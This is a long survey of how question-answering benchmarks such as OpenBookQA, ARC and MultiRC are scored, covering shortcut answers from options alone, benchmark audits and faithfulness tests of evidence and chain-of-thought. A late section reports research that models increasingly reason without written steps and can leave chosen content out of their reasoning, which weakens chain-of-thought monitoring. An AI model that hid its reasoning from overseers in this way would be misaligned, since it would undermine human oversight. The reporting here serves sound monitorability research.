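Large language models can do better than chance without the question, even with no training on the dataset. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options from 1,000 questions in each of ARC, MMLU (college subjects) and Super GPQA (graduate subjects), and told them to use any strategy necessary. Every model did well above chance. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC without the questions, compared with the 33.9% that question match scored with them in 2018.

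Many of these models can write out their reasoning before they answer. This helped in most of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models had the full question, but in only 15 of them when they had just the options. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer on the options alone raised its score only slightly.

One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, a reaction that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. When shown only the options, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen, a cue unrelated to heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a right answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

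### A cue, or a good guess at the question

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues treat this kind of success as a basic weakness of multiple choice. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a version with ten options, where guessing gives 10%. Without the training, it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro.

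The trained scores are minimums, since a better classifier might find more differences between right and wrong options. They measure how much the options reveal about the answer, but not how often a model uses that information. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model given the complete question does not necessarily use it.

Balepur and colleagues argue that answering correctly from the options alone is not always a flaw. A student who has forgotten part of a course can often work out what a question is about from its options, which takes knowledge of the subject. To see whether models do the same, the researchers read 180 examples of three models' reasoning about ARC options, half of which led to right answers. In some, the model chose an option using a shallow cue, such as 1.5 being the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options, noticed what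 several options had in common or guessed the missing question. Shallow cues were more common in the examples that led to wrong answers.

When a model guessed the question and then picked the right option, its guess matched the meaning of the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it picked a wrong option. On MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%.

This is good evidence that models can recover the question, but it doesn't prove that they used it to find the answer. A model could find the right option through a cue and then invent a question to suit it, and a question that suits the right answer is more likely to match the real one. The models may also have seen the questions in training. The researchers couldn't rule this out, although no guess repeated a question word for word.

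Balepur and colleagues also checked whether the written reasoning was informative. GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its reasoning more than 90% of the time, and when the researchers planted cues in the options, such as duplicates, the reasoning mentioned them. These results show that the reasoning is consistent with the answers, but not that it produced them. The researchers call them soft evidence.

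If a model guesses the question from the options and then answers correctly, this is weaker evidence of the intended skill on a multi-hop benchmark than on other benchmarks. For example, a model that sees only the options of the steel spoon question could guess that it is about conducting heat, and choose the spoon because it knows that metal spoons get hot in soup. The model would be using real knowledge, but only one fact, and the question was meant to require two.

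### An audit of OpenBookQA and QASC

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, turned the distinction between cues and guessed questions into an automatic check. In one of their examples, the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it notices that the others don't break down and guesses that the question is about recycling.

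To tell the two apart, the tool gives the options to three models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The models reason step by step, choose an option and then guess the question. GPT-5 judges whether the guess means the same as the real question. If the models chose correctly but guessed the wrong question, the tool reports a shortcut.

The tool also looks for questions that already appear online and questions that are poorly written. For the first, it searches the web for each question together with its answer, and a language model decides whether any page contains the same question. A page that only states the relevant fact doesn't count. For the second, language models check each question against 19 rules that educators use for writing exams, such as the rule that all the options should fit the grammar of the question. The researchers ran the tool on 12 datasets, including OpenBookQA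 and QASC.

| Share of questions | OpenBookQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|
| Models chose correctly from the options alone | 51% | 13% |
| Shortcut: right option, wrong guess at the question | 21% | 4% |
| Copy of the question found online | 4% | 6% |
| At least two broken writing rules | 90% | 97% |

The 51% on OpenBookQA nearly matches the odd-one-out solver's score in 2018, although that solver had trained on thousands of the dataset's questions. On QASC, which has eight options per question, 13% is no better than guessing. QASC's extra wrong options were chosen because they fooled programs, and this seems to have worked on much later models too.

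By the tool's measure, fewer than half of OpenBookQA's 51% are shortcuts. Some of those may be luck, because a model that is right by chance will usually infer the wrong question. If three models each picked at random from four options, at least two would be right on about 16% of the questions. With eight options, they would be right on about 4%, which is also QASC's shortcut rate.

The tool can also miss shortcuts. Each model guesses the question after it has started reasoning about the answer, so it can use a cue first and find a matching question later. The tool would then count the answer as legitimate.

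### How well the judges agree with people

Balepur and colleagues compared the tool's judgements with 8,042 human ones. They reported simple agreement and Cohen's κ, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected if the two had judged at random, each keeping its usual share of "yes" and "no". A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a κ of 1 means perfect agreement. The table shows the best judge overall for each flaw, and the score a judge would get by always giving the same verdict.

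| Flaw | Best judge | Agreement with people | Same verdict every time | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | GPT-5 | 82% | 64% | 0.61 |
| Copies online | GPT-5 with Google search | 71% | 54% | 0.44 |
| Writing errors | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 74% | 0.53 |

Two people who judged the same 50 items agreed on 84% of the shortcuts, so GPT-5 did nearly as well as a second person. But the people only compared the guessed question with the real one. Their agreement supports that comparison, not the claim that a model that guessed the question correctly used it to choose the answer.

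The search for copies is the weakest check. About 86% of the copies it found were real, but it missed many that people found, because Google's search API returns fewer pages than its public website. The 4% and 6% therefore probably understate the share of questions with copies online. They may also understate the share that models were trained on, since a developer could train on a downloaded copy of the whole dataset. On OpenBookQA, ten models scored 86% on average on the questions with copies and 87% on the others, so there is no sign that the copies helped.

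The high rate of writing errors partly reflects OpenBookQA's format. One rule requires a question to state its problem without help from the options. The question about the moon's craters begins "The moon's surface" and relies on the options to finish the sentence. The question about an approaching car is also an unfinished sentence. Many people would still call these reasonable questions. But the ten models scored lower on questions that broke at least two rules, averaging 86% compared with 92% on the rest. On QASC, the averages were 60% and 70%.

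Shortcuts had no such effect on OpenBookQA, where the models scored 86% on questions with shortcuts and 87% on those without. They did better on questions that could be answered from the options alone, with or without a shortcut, than on the rest (90% against 84%). Balepur and colleagues see this as a reason not to treat every correct answer from the options alone as a flaw. When they pooled all 12 datasets and removed the questions with shortcuts, the ranking of the ten models stayed the same. Removing questions with writing errors moved some models by up to two places.

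### Repairing the options

Better distractors can reduce this problem, but they tend to introduce others. QASC's distractors nearly eliminate success at answering from the options alone, though some of them make no sense with the question.

MMLU-Pro used a language model to write extra wrong options. Scores fell as intended, but BenchMarker's judges found implausible wrong options in 17% of the questions, up from 7% in MMLU, and more than one right answer in 22%, up from 10%. In one question about how an atomic number changes, the right answer is "zero", and the added wrong options include "does not change". Some of the drop in scores therefore came from models choosing a right answer that the benchmark marks as wrong.

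Removing bad questions can also fail. GoldenSwag is a version of HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a text continues, filtered to make it harder to answer from the options alone. Without the question, Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

### Asking the question without options

The other remedy is to remove the options. *Open-LLM-Leaderboard* (2024) did this with multiple-choice questions from nine datasets and used a language model to grade the free-form answers. The paper reports high agreement between these grades and human grades.

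Chandak and colleagues use a method they call answer matching. A model receives only the question and writes an answer. A second model then receives the question, the written answer and the reference answer, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing, without having to verify that the written answer is true.

The researchers first tested this on mathematics problems, where software can check the answers exactly. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which resembles κ. Grading by a small matching model scored 0.97, and ordinary multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because models picked the right options for problems they couldn't solve unaided. They also tried showing the model one option at a time and asking whether it was correct, with credit only if it judged them all correctly. This method, which is close to how exact match works on MultiRC, scored 0.43, better than ordinary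 multiple choice but far below matching.

One study had models answer questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in their own words, and graded the answers by hand. Recent models that judge whether an answer matches the reference agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. On GPQA-Diamond, models scored more than 20% lower without the options. Grading by matching also changed the ranking of the models. It cost no more than multiple choice, because models write longer responses when they have options to consider.

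These results apply only to questions that have one right answer and make sense without their options. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions to meet those conditions, and OpenBookQA would probably lose many too. Without the options, "Which of these would let the most heat travel through?" cannot be answered, and "The moon's surface" has many true endings. The reference answer for what a hawk in the desert may occasionally enjoy is "a reptile", but "a mouse" would also be right.

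MultiRC's questions are clearer without their answer options, since the paragraph determines the answers. A benchmark builder could use all the correct options as reference answers, but they won't include every correct wording. More than a quarter of the questions call for yes, no, true or false, so a model could still get half of those right by guessing.

The matching model would also have trouble deciding whether "the kindergarten teacher" means the same as "Timothy", because nothing in the question or the reference answer connects them. It would need the film plot, and it would then have to follow the same chain of references as the model it is grading.

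## Checking the evidence a model used

Besides grading answers, a researcher can examine the sentences a model relied on, the facts it combined or the steps it wrote down. This suits inferred answers because the answer's words don't have to appear in a text. The researcher needs a record of good evidence for comparison, which MultiRC provides as supporting sentences, WorldTree as explanations and OpenBookQA as core facts.

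Evidence is plausible if it convinces a person that the answer is right, and faithful if the program actually used it. If a program picked the steel spoon because it was the odd one out, then cited the fact that metal conducts heat, its evidence would be plausible but not faithful.

### Marked sentences in MultiRC

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each answer, and converts them to one format. For MultiRC, it turns every answer option into a separate item labeled true or false. Its MultiRC test set is the original development set, converted the same way.

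Evidence sentences are marked for each question, so all of its answer options share them. This works better for right options than for wrong ones. For example, a careful reader might reject "hunting skills" as something children learn from games after finding the phrase in a sentence about big cats. Only the sentences about games and sports are marked, so a program that cited the cat sentence would lose credit.

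Members of the team also marked the evidence in 99 MultiRC passages. Their marks included 91% of the words in the original marks, but about 30% of the words they chose were not in the original marks. If people differ this much, a program may have used the passage correctly even if it cites sentences that were not originally marked.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

To test faithfulness, ERASER removes the evidence and measures how the program's confidence changes. Let x be the whole input, r the evidence, and x∖r the input without the evidence. Let m(x) be the probability that the program gives to the label it chose when it saw everything. Then

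comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

High comprehensiveness means that the program's confidence fell when the evidence was removed. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because it means that the program's confidence was almost as high with the evidence alone as with the whole text.

Suppose a program accepts "18" as Dirk Diggler's age when he met Reed, with a probability of 0.90. The table gives invented results for three choices of evidence.

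| Evidence | m(x∖r), without the evidence | m(r), evidence alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year and year of meeting | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Birth year only | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Leaving school at 16 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Comprehensiveness is the same in the first two rows because removing either date makes the subtraction impossible. Only sufficiency shows that the birth year is half of the evidence. If a paragraph gave the birth year twice, removing one of the two sentences would not affect the program's answer, so comprehensiveness would be low even if the program had used that sentence.

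Wrong options give little information, as in other tests that remove a sentence. A program that rejects the option "22" will usually still reject it without the evidence, so comprehensiveness for that option will be near zero, which probably lowers the average.

DeYoung and colleagues compared three ways of finding the words that mattered most to a model. Attention weights control how much each word contributes to a combined representation. Gradients measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the text and fits a second, simpler model to the results. They removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and averaged the changes in probability. All the rows below are for the same model on MultiRC, so its answers are the same in each.

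| How the words were ranked | Match with people's marks | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.244 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| Gradients | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.064 |
| LIME | 0.208 | 0.213 | −0.079 |
| At random | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

The words attention picked out matched people's marks best, but removing them affected the model hardly more than removing random words. LIME's words matched the marks less well, but removing them had a much larger effect. LIME's negative sufficiency score means that the model was more confident with those words alone than with the whole paragraph. LIME has an advantage here because it finds important words by altering the text, which is also how the score is calculated. Even so, a researcher who looked only at the marks would have preferred attention, whose words affected the model least.

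The two faithfulness scores can also mislead, because a program may respond differently to text with parts removed than to complete text. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploits this with a procedure that detects whether the input is complete and adjusts the program's confidence to suit the test. On a set of medical trial reports, the procedure raised the comprehensiveness score from 0.13 to 0.61 for attention and from 0.05 to 0.65 for a random ranking, while the F1 score for the program's answers stayed at 58.2. Ordinary programs are not trained to do this, but the experiment shows that a high score does not guarantee good evidence.

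### Answering only from the chosen sentences

Another design ensures that the evidence is faithful by splitting the program into two parts. The first selects some of the text, and the second receives only that selection and answers from it. How the first part chooses the text remains unknown, and it might determine an answer first and then select sentences that support it.

DeYoung and colleagues tested several programs of this kind on MultiRC, and *Why do you think that?* (2020) added some that select one or two whole sentences. The answer score in the table averages the F1 for right options with the F1 for wrong ones. On this scale, guessing by coin toss scores about 50, and accepting every option scores about 30.

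| Program | Trained on the marks? | Answer score | Overlap with marked words, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-part program | Yes | 61.4 | 14.0 |
| Two BERT networks | Yes | 63.3 | 41.2 |
| Two parts trained together | Yes | 65.5 | 45.6 |
| One sentence | No | 65.2 | 20.9 |
| One sentence | Yes | 67.4 | 45.0 |
| Two sentences | No | 66.7 | 27.7 |
| Two sentences | Yes | 65.5 | 49.0 |

The programs' answer scores lie within six points of one another, but their overlap with the sentences people marked ranges from 14 to 49. Training the one-sentence program on the marked sentences made its choices much more like people's and improved its answers by about two points. On this evidence, overlap with the marked sentences is a poor guide to how well a program answers.

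Programs limited to one sentence also did as well as those with two on MultiRC, whose questions should need several. The test items include the questions that failed MultiRC's one-sentence check, which partly explains the result. The programs were also weak, so their correct answers may have come mostly from the easier questions.

### Ranking the facts of an explanation

WorldTree keeps all its facts in one store instead of giving each question a passage whose sentences can be marked. A program can be given a question and its correct answer, then rank the roughly 9,000 facts in the second version by how useful they are for explaining the answer. TextGraphs, a workshop series on graph-based language processing, ran this task as a contest from 2019 to 2021.

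The usual score is mean average precision (MAP). For one question, let G be the number of facts in the annotators' explanation. Then

AP = (1/G) × Σ (explanation facts in the top k) / k

The sum covers only the ranks k that hold a fact from the explanation, and MAP is the average of AP over all questions. Suppose an explanation has three facts and a program ranks them 1, 3 and 6. AP is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3, or 0.72. If the fact at rank 2 also belongs in the explanation but the annotators left it out, counting it would raise AP to (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/3 + 4/6) / 4, or 0.92.

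Four teams entered the TextGraphs shared task in 2019. The runner-up, described in *ASU at TextGraphs 2019 Shared Task* (2019), used a language model to judge each fact's relevance and then re-ranked the facts in several rounds. The paper's error analysis proposed additions to the annotators' explanations.

*Ranking Facts for Explaining Answers to Elementary Science Questions* (2021) reports that TF-IDF, a simple method that compares texts by their shared words and gives rare words more weight, was surprisingly effective. WorldTree's shared-word rule probably explains part of this. A good ranking is therefore weak evidence that a program understands why the facts explain the answer. The program is also given the right answer, so the task can't show how it would have found that answer.

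Kalyan and Witteveen (2021) explain in *Textgraphs-15 Shared Task System Description* that earlier contests rewarded programs for finding a single correct explanation, while the 2021 contest rewarded them for finding relevant facts. It used about 250,000 ratings by the science teachers. Because the ratings had several levels, the contest scored rankings with NDCG, which gives more credit for placing highly rated facts near the top and divides the total by the score of a perfect ranking. The winner scored 0.82.

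### One reference explanation is not enough

Jansen and colleagues used the same ratings to measure how inaccurately the old method had scored programs. They ranked the facts with three programs. BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, were trained on the annotators' explanations, and TFR-BERT was trained on the teachers' ratings.

| Program | MAP, annotators' explanation | MAP, facts rated important or core | MAP, all relevant facts | NDCG |
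|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| TFR-BERT | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.81 |

TFR-BERT ranked last when scored against the annotators' explanations and first when scored against the facts that teachers rated as important. It was trained on the teachers' ratings, which gave it an advantage on the second measure. The results therefore don't establish which program is best, but they do show that the choice of reference can reverse the order.

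Whole explanations were harder to score than rankings. In one example, the question is what will most likely happen when people clear trees from land, and the answer is soil erosion. The annotators' explanation is that a tree is a plant, roots are part of a plant, plant roots inhibit soil erosion, and removing an inhibitor causes a process to happen. A program's explanation included the facts that tree roots decrease soil erosion and that erosion increases as deforestation increases. This explanation is good, but it scored zero because it shared no facts with the annotators' explanation.

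Jansen and colleagues then had three programs write explanations averaging eight facts for 50 questions, and compared automatic scores with human judgements. Relevance is the share of an explanation's facts that bear on the question, and the automatic relevance score already used the teachers' ratings. For completeness, the automatic score required every fact from the annotators' explanation that the teachers had rated important or core, while the human judges decided whether the facts led from the question to the answer without a significant gap.

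| Program | Relevance, automatic | Relevance, people | Complete, automatic | Complete, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, which generates the facts as text | 53% | 82% | 10% | 44% |
| TFR-BERT, top eight facts | 72% | 93% | 36% | 72% |
| Schemas, patterns filled with facts | 74% | 79% | 21% | 44% |

People found at least twice as many complete explanations as the automatic score did. They also rated T5 and the schemas equal, although the automatic score put the schemas well ahead. One of the researchers made most of the judgements, and a teacher agreed with 89% of the completeness judgements. With only 50 questions, the percentages could be off by more than ten points, but the gaps between the human and automatic scores are larger than that.

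Adding reference explanations helps when explanations are short. Jansen and colleagues describe the R4C dataset, in which crowdworkers wrote three explanations for each of a selected set of HotpotQA questions, and each program was scored against the explanation it matched best. Most of those explanations had two parts, but an explanation with six or eight small facts has too many good variants to list.

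### Trees of small entailments

A list of facts doesn't record how they combine. For *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021), Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues asked annotators to write that down too. Their dataset, EntailmentBank, has 1,840 trees for grade-school science questions, with facts mostly from WorldTree, and took about 600 hours of paid work. The Entailer program was trained on single steps from these trees.

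The root of each tree is a statement that combines the question and its correct answer, and the leaves are known facts. The items between them are intermediate conclusions, each of which a person would typically infer from the items directly below it. For example, the facts that a mirror is a kind of reflective object and that a reflective object reflects light waves lead to the conclusion that a mirror reflects light waves. The average tree has 7.6 items and 3.2 steps, and the largest have 17 steps.

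Dalvi and colleagues trained a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to write such trees. The model received the root in each of three tasks. In the first, it was also given just the necessary facts. In the second, those facts were mixed with distractors, making 30 sentences in all. In the third, it had to search a large store of facts.

To score a tree, software first pairs its intermediate conclusions with those of the annotators' tree, according to which leaves lie beneath them. It then compares four things:

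- Leaves: whether the program chose the right facts.
- Steps: whether each step combines the same items as in the annotators' tree.
- Intermediates: whether the conclusions mean about the same, judged by a program that compares sentences.
- Overall: whether all of the above are entirely right.

| Task | Leaves, F1 | Steps, F1 | Intermediates, F1 | Whole tree right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary facts only | 99.0 | 51.5 | 71.2 | 35.3% |
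| With distractors | 89.1 | 41.4 | 66.2 | 25.6% |
| Search a store of facts | 39.9 | 7.4 | 35.9 | 2.9% |

The drop in the last row comes partly from the search, which found only 66% of the necessary facts on average. A single missing fact can break a tree. One question asks why mosquitoes move toward carbon dioxide, and the answer is that doing so helps them find food. Without the fact that mosquitoes eat animal blood, the program couldn't conclude that animals are food for mosquitoes, which the rest of the argument depended on.

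The scoring was again too strict. If the annotators combined three facts in one step and the program first combined two of them, then added the third, its argument is just as good, but its score for steps is zero. When the researchers judged 50 trees from the easiest task by hand, they accepted 58%, compared with 35.6% from the automatic comparison.

They also examined 100 single steps from trees with errors. Thirty were correct and 13 were nearly correct. Of the other 57, 47% had conclusions that didn't follow from the facts in that step, and 41% had conclusions that only repeated one of the facts.

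### Checking steps without a reference

Judging each step on its own merits doesn't require matching one particular tree. Some of Entailer's training examples came from people who judged steps this way. A language model can learn to do the same, but it may approve steps that only sound right.

Proof software is stricter, but mistakes in translating the sentences into logic count against the reasoning, as they do with WorldTree's explanations. More recent work applies formal checking to a model's own written reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), a paper on measuring such reasoning, cites NSF-CoT, a method for formally verifying written reasoning about a supplied text. MultiRC would suit such a method better than OpenBookQA because its paragraphs should contain the premises. A prover would still reject some answers that typical readers accept, such as the one about who is stalking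 Mary.

Valid steps also don't guarantee faithfulness. The program that wrote EntailmentBank trees had the right answer before it wrote the first step, and a language model can likewise produce an answer first and then construct a sound argument for it.

### Cutting reasoning short

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answers depended on this reasoning. They used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, including OpenBookQA, and collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question, with an average length of four sentences.

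In one test, the model's reasoning was cut off after each sentence and the model was asked for its answer. If it gave the same answer after one sentence as after four, the last three hadn't changed the answer. In another test, a second model was prompted to add a mistake to one sentence, and the original model continued the reasoning from there and answered. At least 80% of the rewritten sentences contained a plausible mistake.

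The last two columns of the table measure how much the answers depended on the reasoning. Each is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the reasoning or inserted a mistake.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed when cut short | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA, algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
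| LogiQA, logic | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU, college subjects | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| OpenBookQA | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC, harder questions | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC, easier questions | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Reasoning changed the model's answer on fewer than 10% of OpenBookQA questions, compared with more than 60% of AQuA questions. The better the model did without reasoning, the less its answers depended on the reasoning it wrote. This makes the rate of changed answers hard to interpret on its own, since reasoning can't do much for a model that already has the right answer. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) challenges such measures on these grounds. Lanham and colleagues had suspected something similar and tested models of different sizes. On seven of the eight datasets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after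 reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model.

For OpenBookQA, the result means that the model mostly didn't work out its answers in the written steps. It doesn't show whether the model combined the two facts internally, remembered the answer or picked the option that differed from the others. The test with mistakes is also ambiguous, because a model that keeps its answer may have ignored the text or corrected the mistake.

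Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, to test whether the extra length let the model do hidden computation. Accuracy didn't rise, and on OpenBookQA it fell slightly. Rewording the reasoning made little difference either, so the choice of words probably did not carry hidden information. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't check any of these tests against the model's real process, because they had no independent view of it.

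Since then, some researchers have used a simple classifier to predict the answer from the model's activations before the model has written its reasoning. A successful prediction suggests that the answer was already there, but the model might still have changed it or not used that information. A stronger test is to alter the activations and see whether the answer changes. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) studies both methods, and *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) examines written steps that have no effect on the answer.

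### Combining facts without writing anything

If a model can combine two facts without writing out the steps, the absence of written steps is no evidence that it took a shortcut. For some time it was unclear whether models could do this, because they might have memorized the right answers. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) rules out memorized answers by training models on invented facts, such as an imaginary person's preferences. The models, which included GPT-4o, failed to combine two invented facts without written steps, but they could succeed when one of the facts was real.

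Newer models do better with real facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, required models to immediately answer questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Always giving the most common answer for each question type would get under 5% right.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
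| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four hops. The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, which, like Lanham and colleagues' dots, contain no information about the question. Without this filler, Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of the two-hop questions and 18% of the three-hop ones. Filler that did not help the 2023 model therefore let a later one do more computation. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, and noted a small chance that some reasoning had stayed hidden.

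The task became easier when the prompt included the facts. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables of the possible values for each hop, and when the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly. Each hop then required only matching a string, so the task was closer to finding a bridge entity in HotpotQA than to inferring an answer in MultiRC.

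Models' ability to solve problems without writing out steps has since grown quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee models are weakening. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute found that, without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take them about six minutes at most. By comparison, a student needs a few seconds to combine the facts that steel is a metal and that metal conducts heat.

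Training choices seem to drive much of this. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better reasoning without written steps to some changes in network design and to lower perplexity, meaning more accurate text prediction, after the first stage of training. A post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the correlation with perplexity.

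In the institute's tests, recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Reasoning about an OpenBookQA question is usually only a few sentences long, so a model has few chances to include the content by mistake. The test doesn't show how often models omit steps without being told to.

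## What current models score and what the scores measure

Some current models do better than people on OpenBookQA without seeing its book. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 22 language models only the questions and options, sometimes with a few worked examples. Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, got up to 94.5% of the test questions right, compared with about 92% for people.

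### Eight years of scores

The table shows how the best OpenBookQA results rose. The results for May 2020 and April 2022 come from OpenCodePapers' *Question Answering on OpenBookQA*, an archive of published scores. Those from July 2022 to April 2024 come from *OpenBookQA*, the official leaderboard run by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

| Date | System | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Small neural network given the core fact | 55.8% |
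| 2019 | BERT-Large with a search for facts | 72.0% |
| May 2020 | UnifiedQA | 87.2% |
| April 2022 | GenMC | 89.8% |
| July 2022 | X-Reasoner | 94% |
| November 2022 | MVP-Tuning, several models combined | 95% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 with a knowledge base | 96% |
| April 2024 | Anthropic's Opus with retrieved sentences and written reasoning | 97% |
| February 2026 | Mistral Small, ten worked examples, no facts | 94.5% |

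In July 2022, X-Reasoner became the first entry on the OpenBookQA leaderboard to pass the human score of 92%. That score is the accuracy of an average worker. Because of how the dataset was filtered, a majority vote of the five workers who checked each question was always correct. MultiRC's human score instead combines the judgements of four people.

The human score on MultiRC is 81.8 F1a, and programs had passed it by January 2021 at the latest. Microsoft Research's *Microsoft DeBERTa surpasses human performance on the SuperGLUE benchmark* (2021) announced a model with a higher average than people on SuperGLUE, the collection that includes MultiRC. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives the averages as 90.3 for the model and 89.8 for people, and warns that the model wasn't necessarily ahead on every task. It was ahead on MultiRC, with 88.2 according to OpenCodePapers' *Question Answering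 on MultiRC*. Programs may have passed the human score on MultiRC in 2019, when Google's T5 averaged 89.3 on SuperGLUE according to CodeSOTA, a site that compiles benchmark results. MultiRC has the second-lowest human score of SuperGLUE's eight main tasks, so it was one of the easier ones to pass.

MultiRC scores then levelled off. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reports MultiRC F1a scores between 88.2 and 89.6 for the five best systems on SuperGLUE's leaderboard. One is Google's PaLM, with 88.7, though OpenCodePapers gives it 90.1, probably from the development set. In May 2023 PaLM 2 scored 88.2 after one worked example, the same as DeBERTa, which had trained on MultiRC's questions.

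### How much a small gap means

With 500 test questions, OpenBookQA can't rank strong models finely. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample of those the builders might have written, the 95% confidence interval extends about this far on either side of p:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model that scores 95% on 500 questions, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 500), or 1.9 points. The model's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 93% to 97%, a range that covers nearly the whole spread of the leaderboard's top four entries.

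Researchers can compare two models more closely if both answered the same questions, because then only the questions on which they disagree matter. A one-point gap is five questions. The evidence is strongest if the better model got five questions right that the other got wrong, and they agreed on everything else. Five disagreements would all favor the same model by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. Any further disagreements would weaken the evidence, so a one-point gap on this test is never statistically significant at that threshold.

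A two-point gap, such as 97% versus 95%, is statistically significant only if the better system missed no more than five questions that the other got right. The leaderboard publishes only total scores, which don't show which questions each system missed.

### The same model in two formats

A model's score also depends on how researchers present the question. In the lettered format, the model receives the question with all four options and picks a letter. In the cloze format, it receives only the question, and software calculates how probable each option is as a continuation. Longer options tend to be less probable because they contain more words, so Lee and colleagues divided the logarithm of each probability by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the option.

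Without worked examples, the 22 models averaged 73.5% on OpenBookQA in the lettered format and 43.9% in the cloze format. The table shows four of them. Each score with ten worked examples is an average over five random choices of examples.

| Model | Lettered, no examples | Lettered, ten examples | Cloze, no examples | Cloze, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.6% | 34.0% | 39.0% | 41.1% |
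| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.6% | 80.0% | 44.8% | 49.2% |
| Mistral Nemo Instruct | 65.8% | 85.0% | 51.4% | 51.8% |
| Mistral Small Instruct | 91.8% | 94.5% | 50.4% | 53.3% |

Giving the models ten examples raised Mistral Nemo's lettered score by 19 points but lowered the smallest Llama's by nearly 10. In the cloze format, Mistral Small scored only slightly higher than Mistral Nemo.

Many OpenBookQA questions make little sense without their options. One asks which of the following poison harms, and the options are a tree, a robot, a house and a car. The cloze format omits the list, so the model has to give "a tree" a higher probability than "a house" without any sign that the answer is one of four things. The model also can't compare the options and pick the tree as the only living thing, and some of the 30-point gap may come from shortcuts of that kind.

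Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, compared four ways of adjusting cloze scores. For all 15 models they tested, the best one on OpenBookQA was

ln(P(a | q) / P(a | u))

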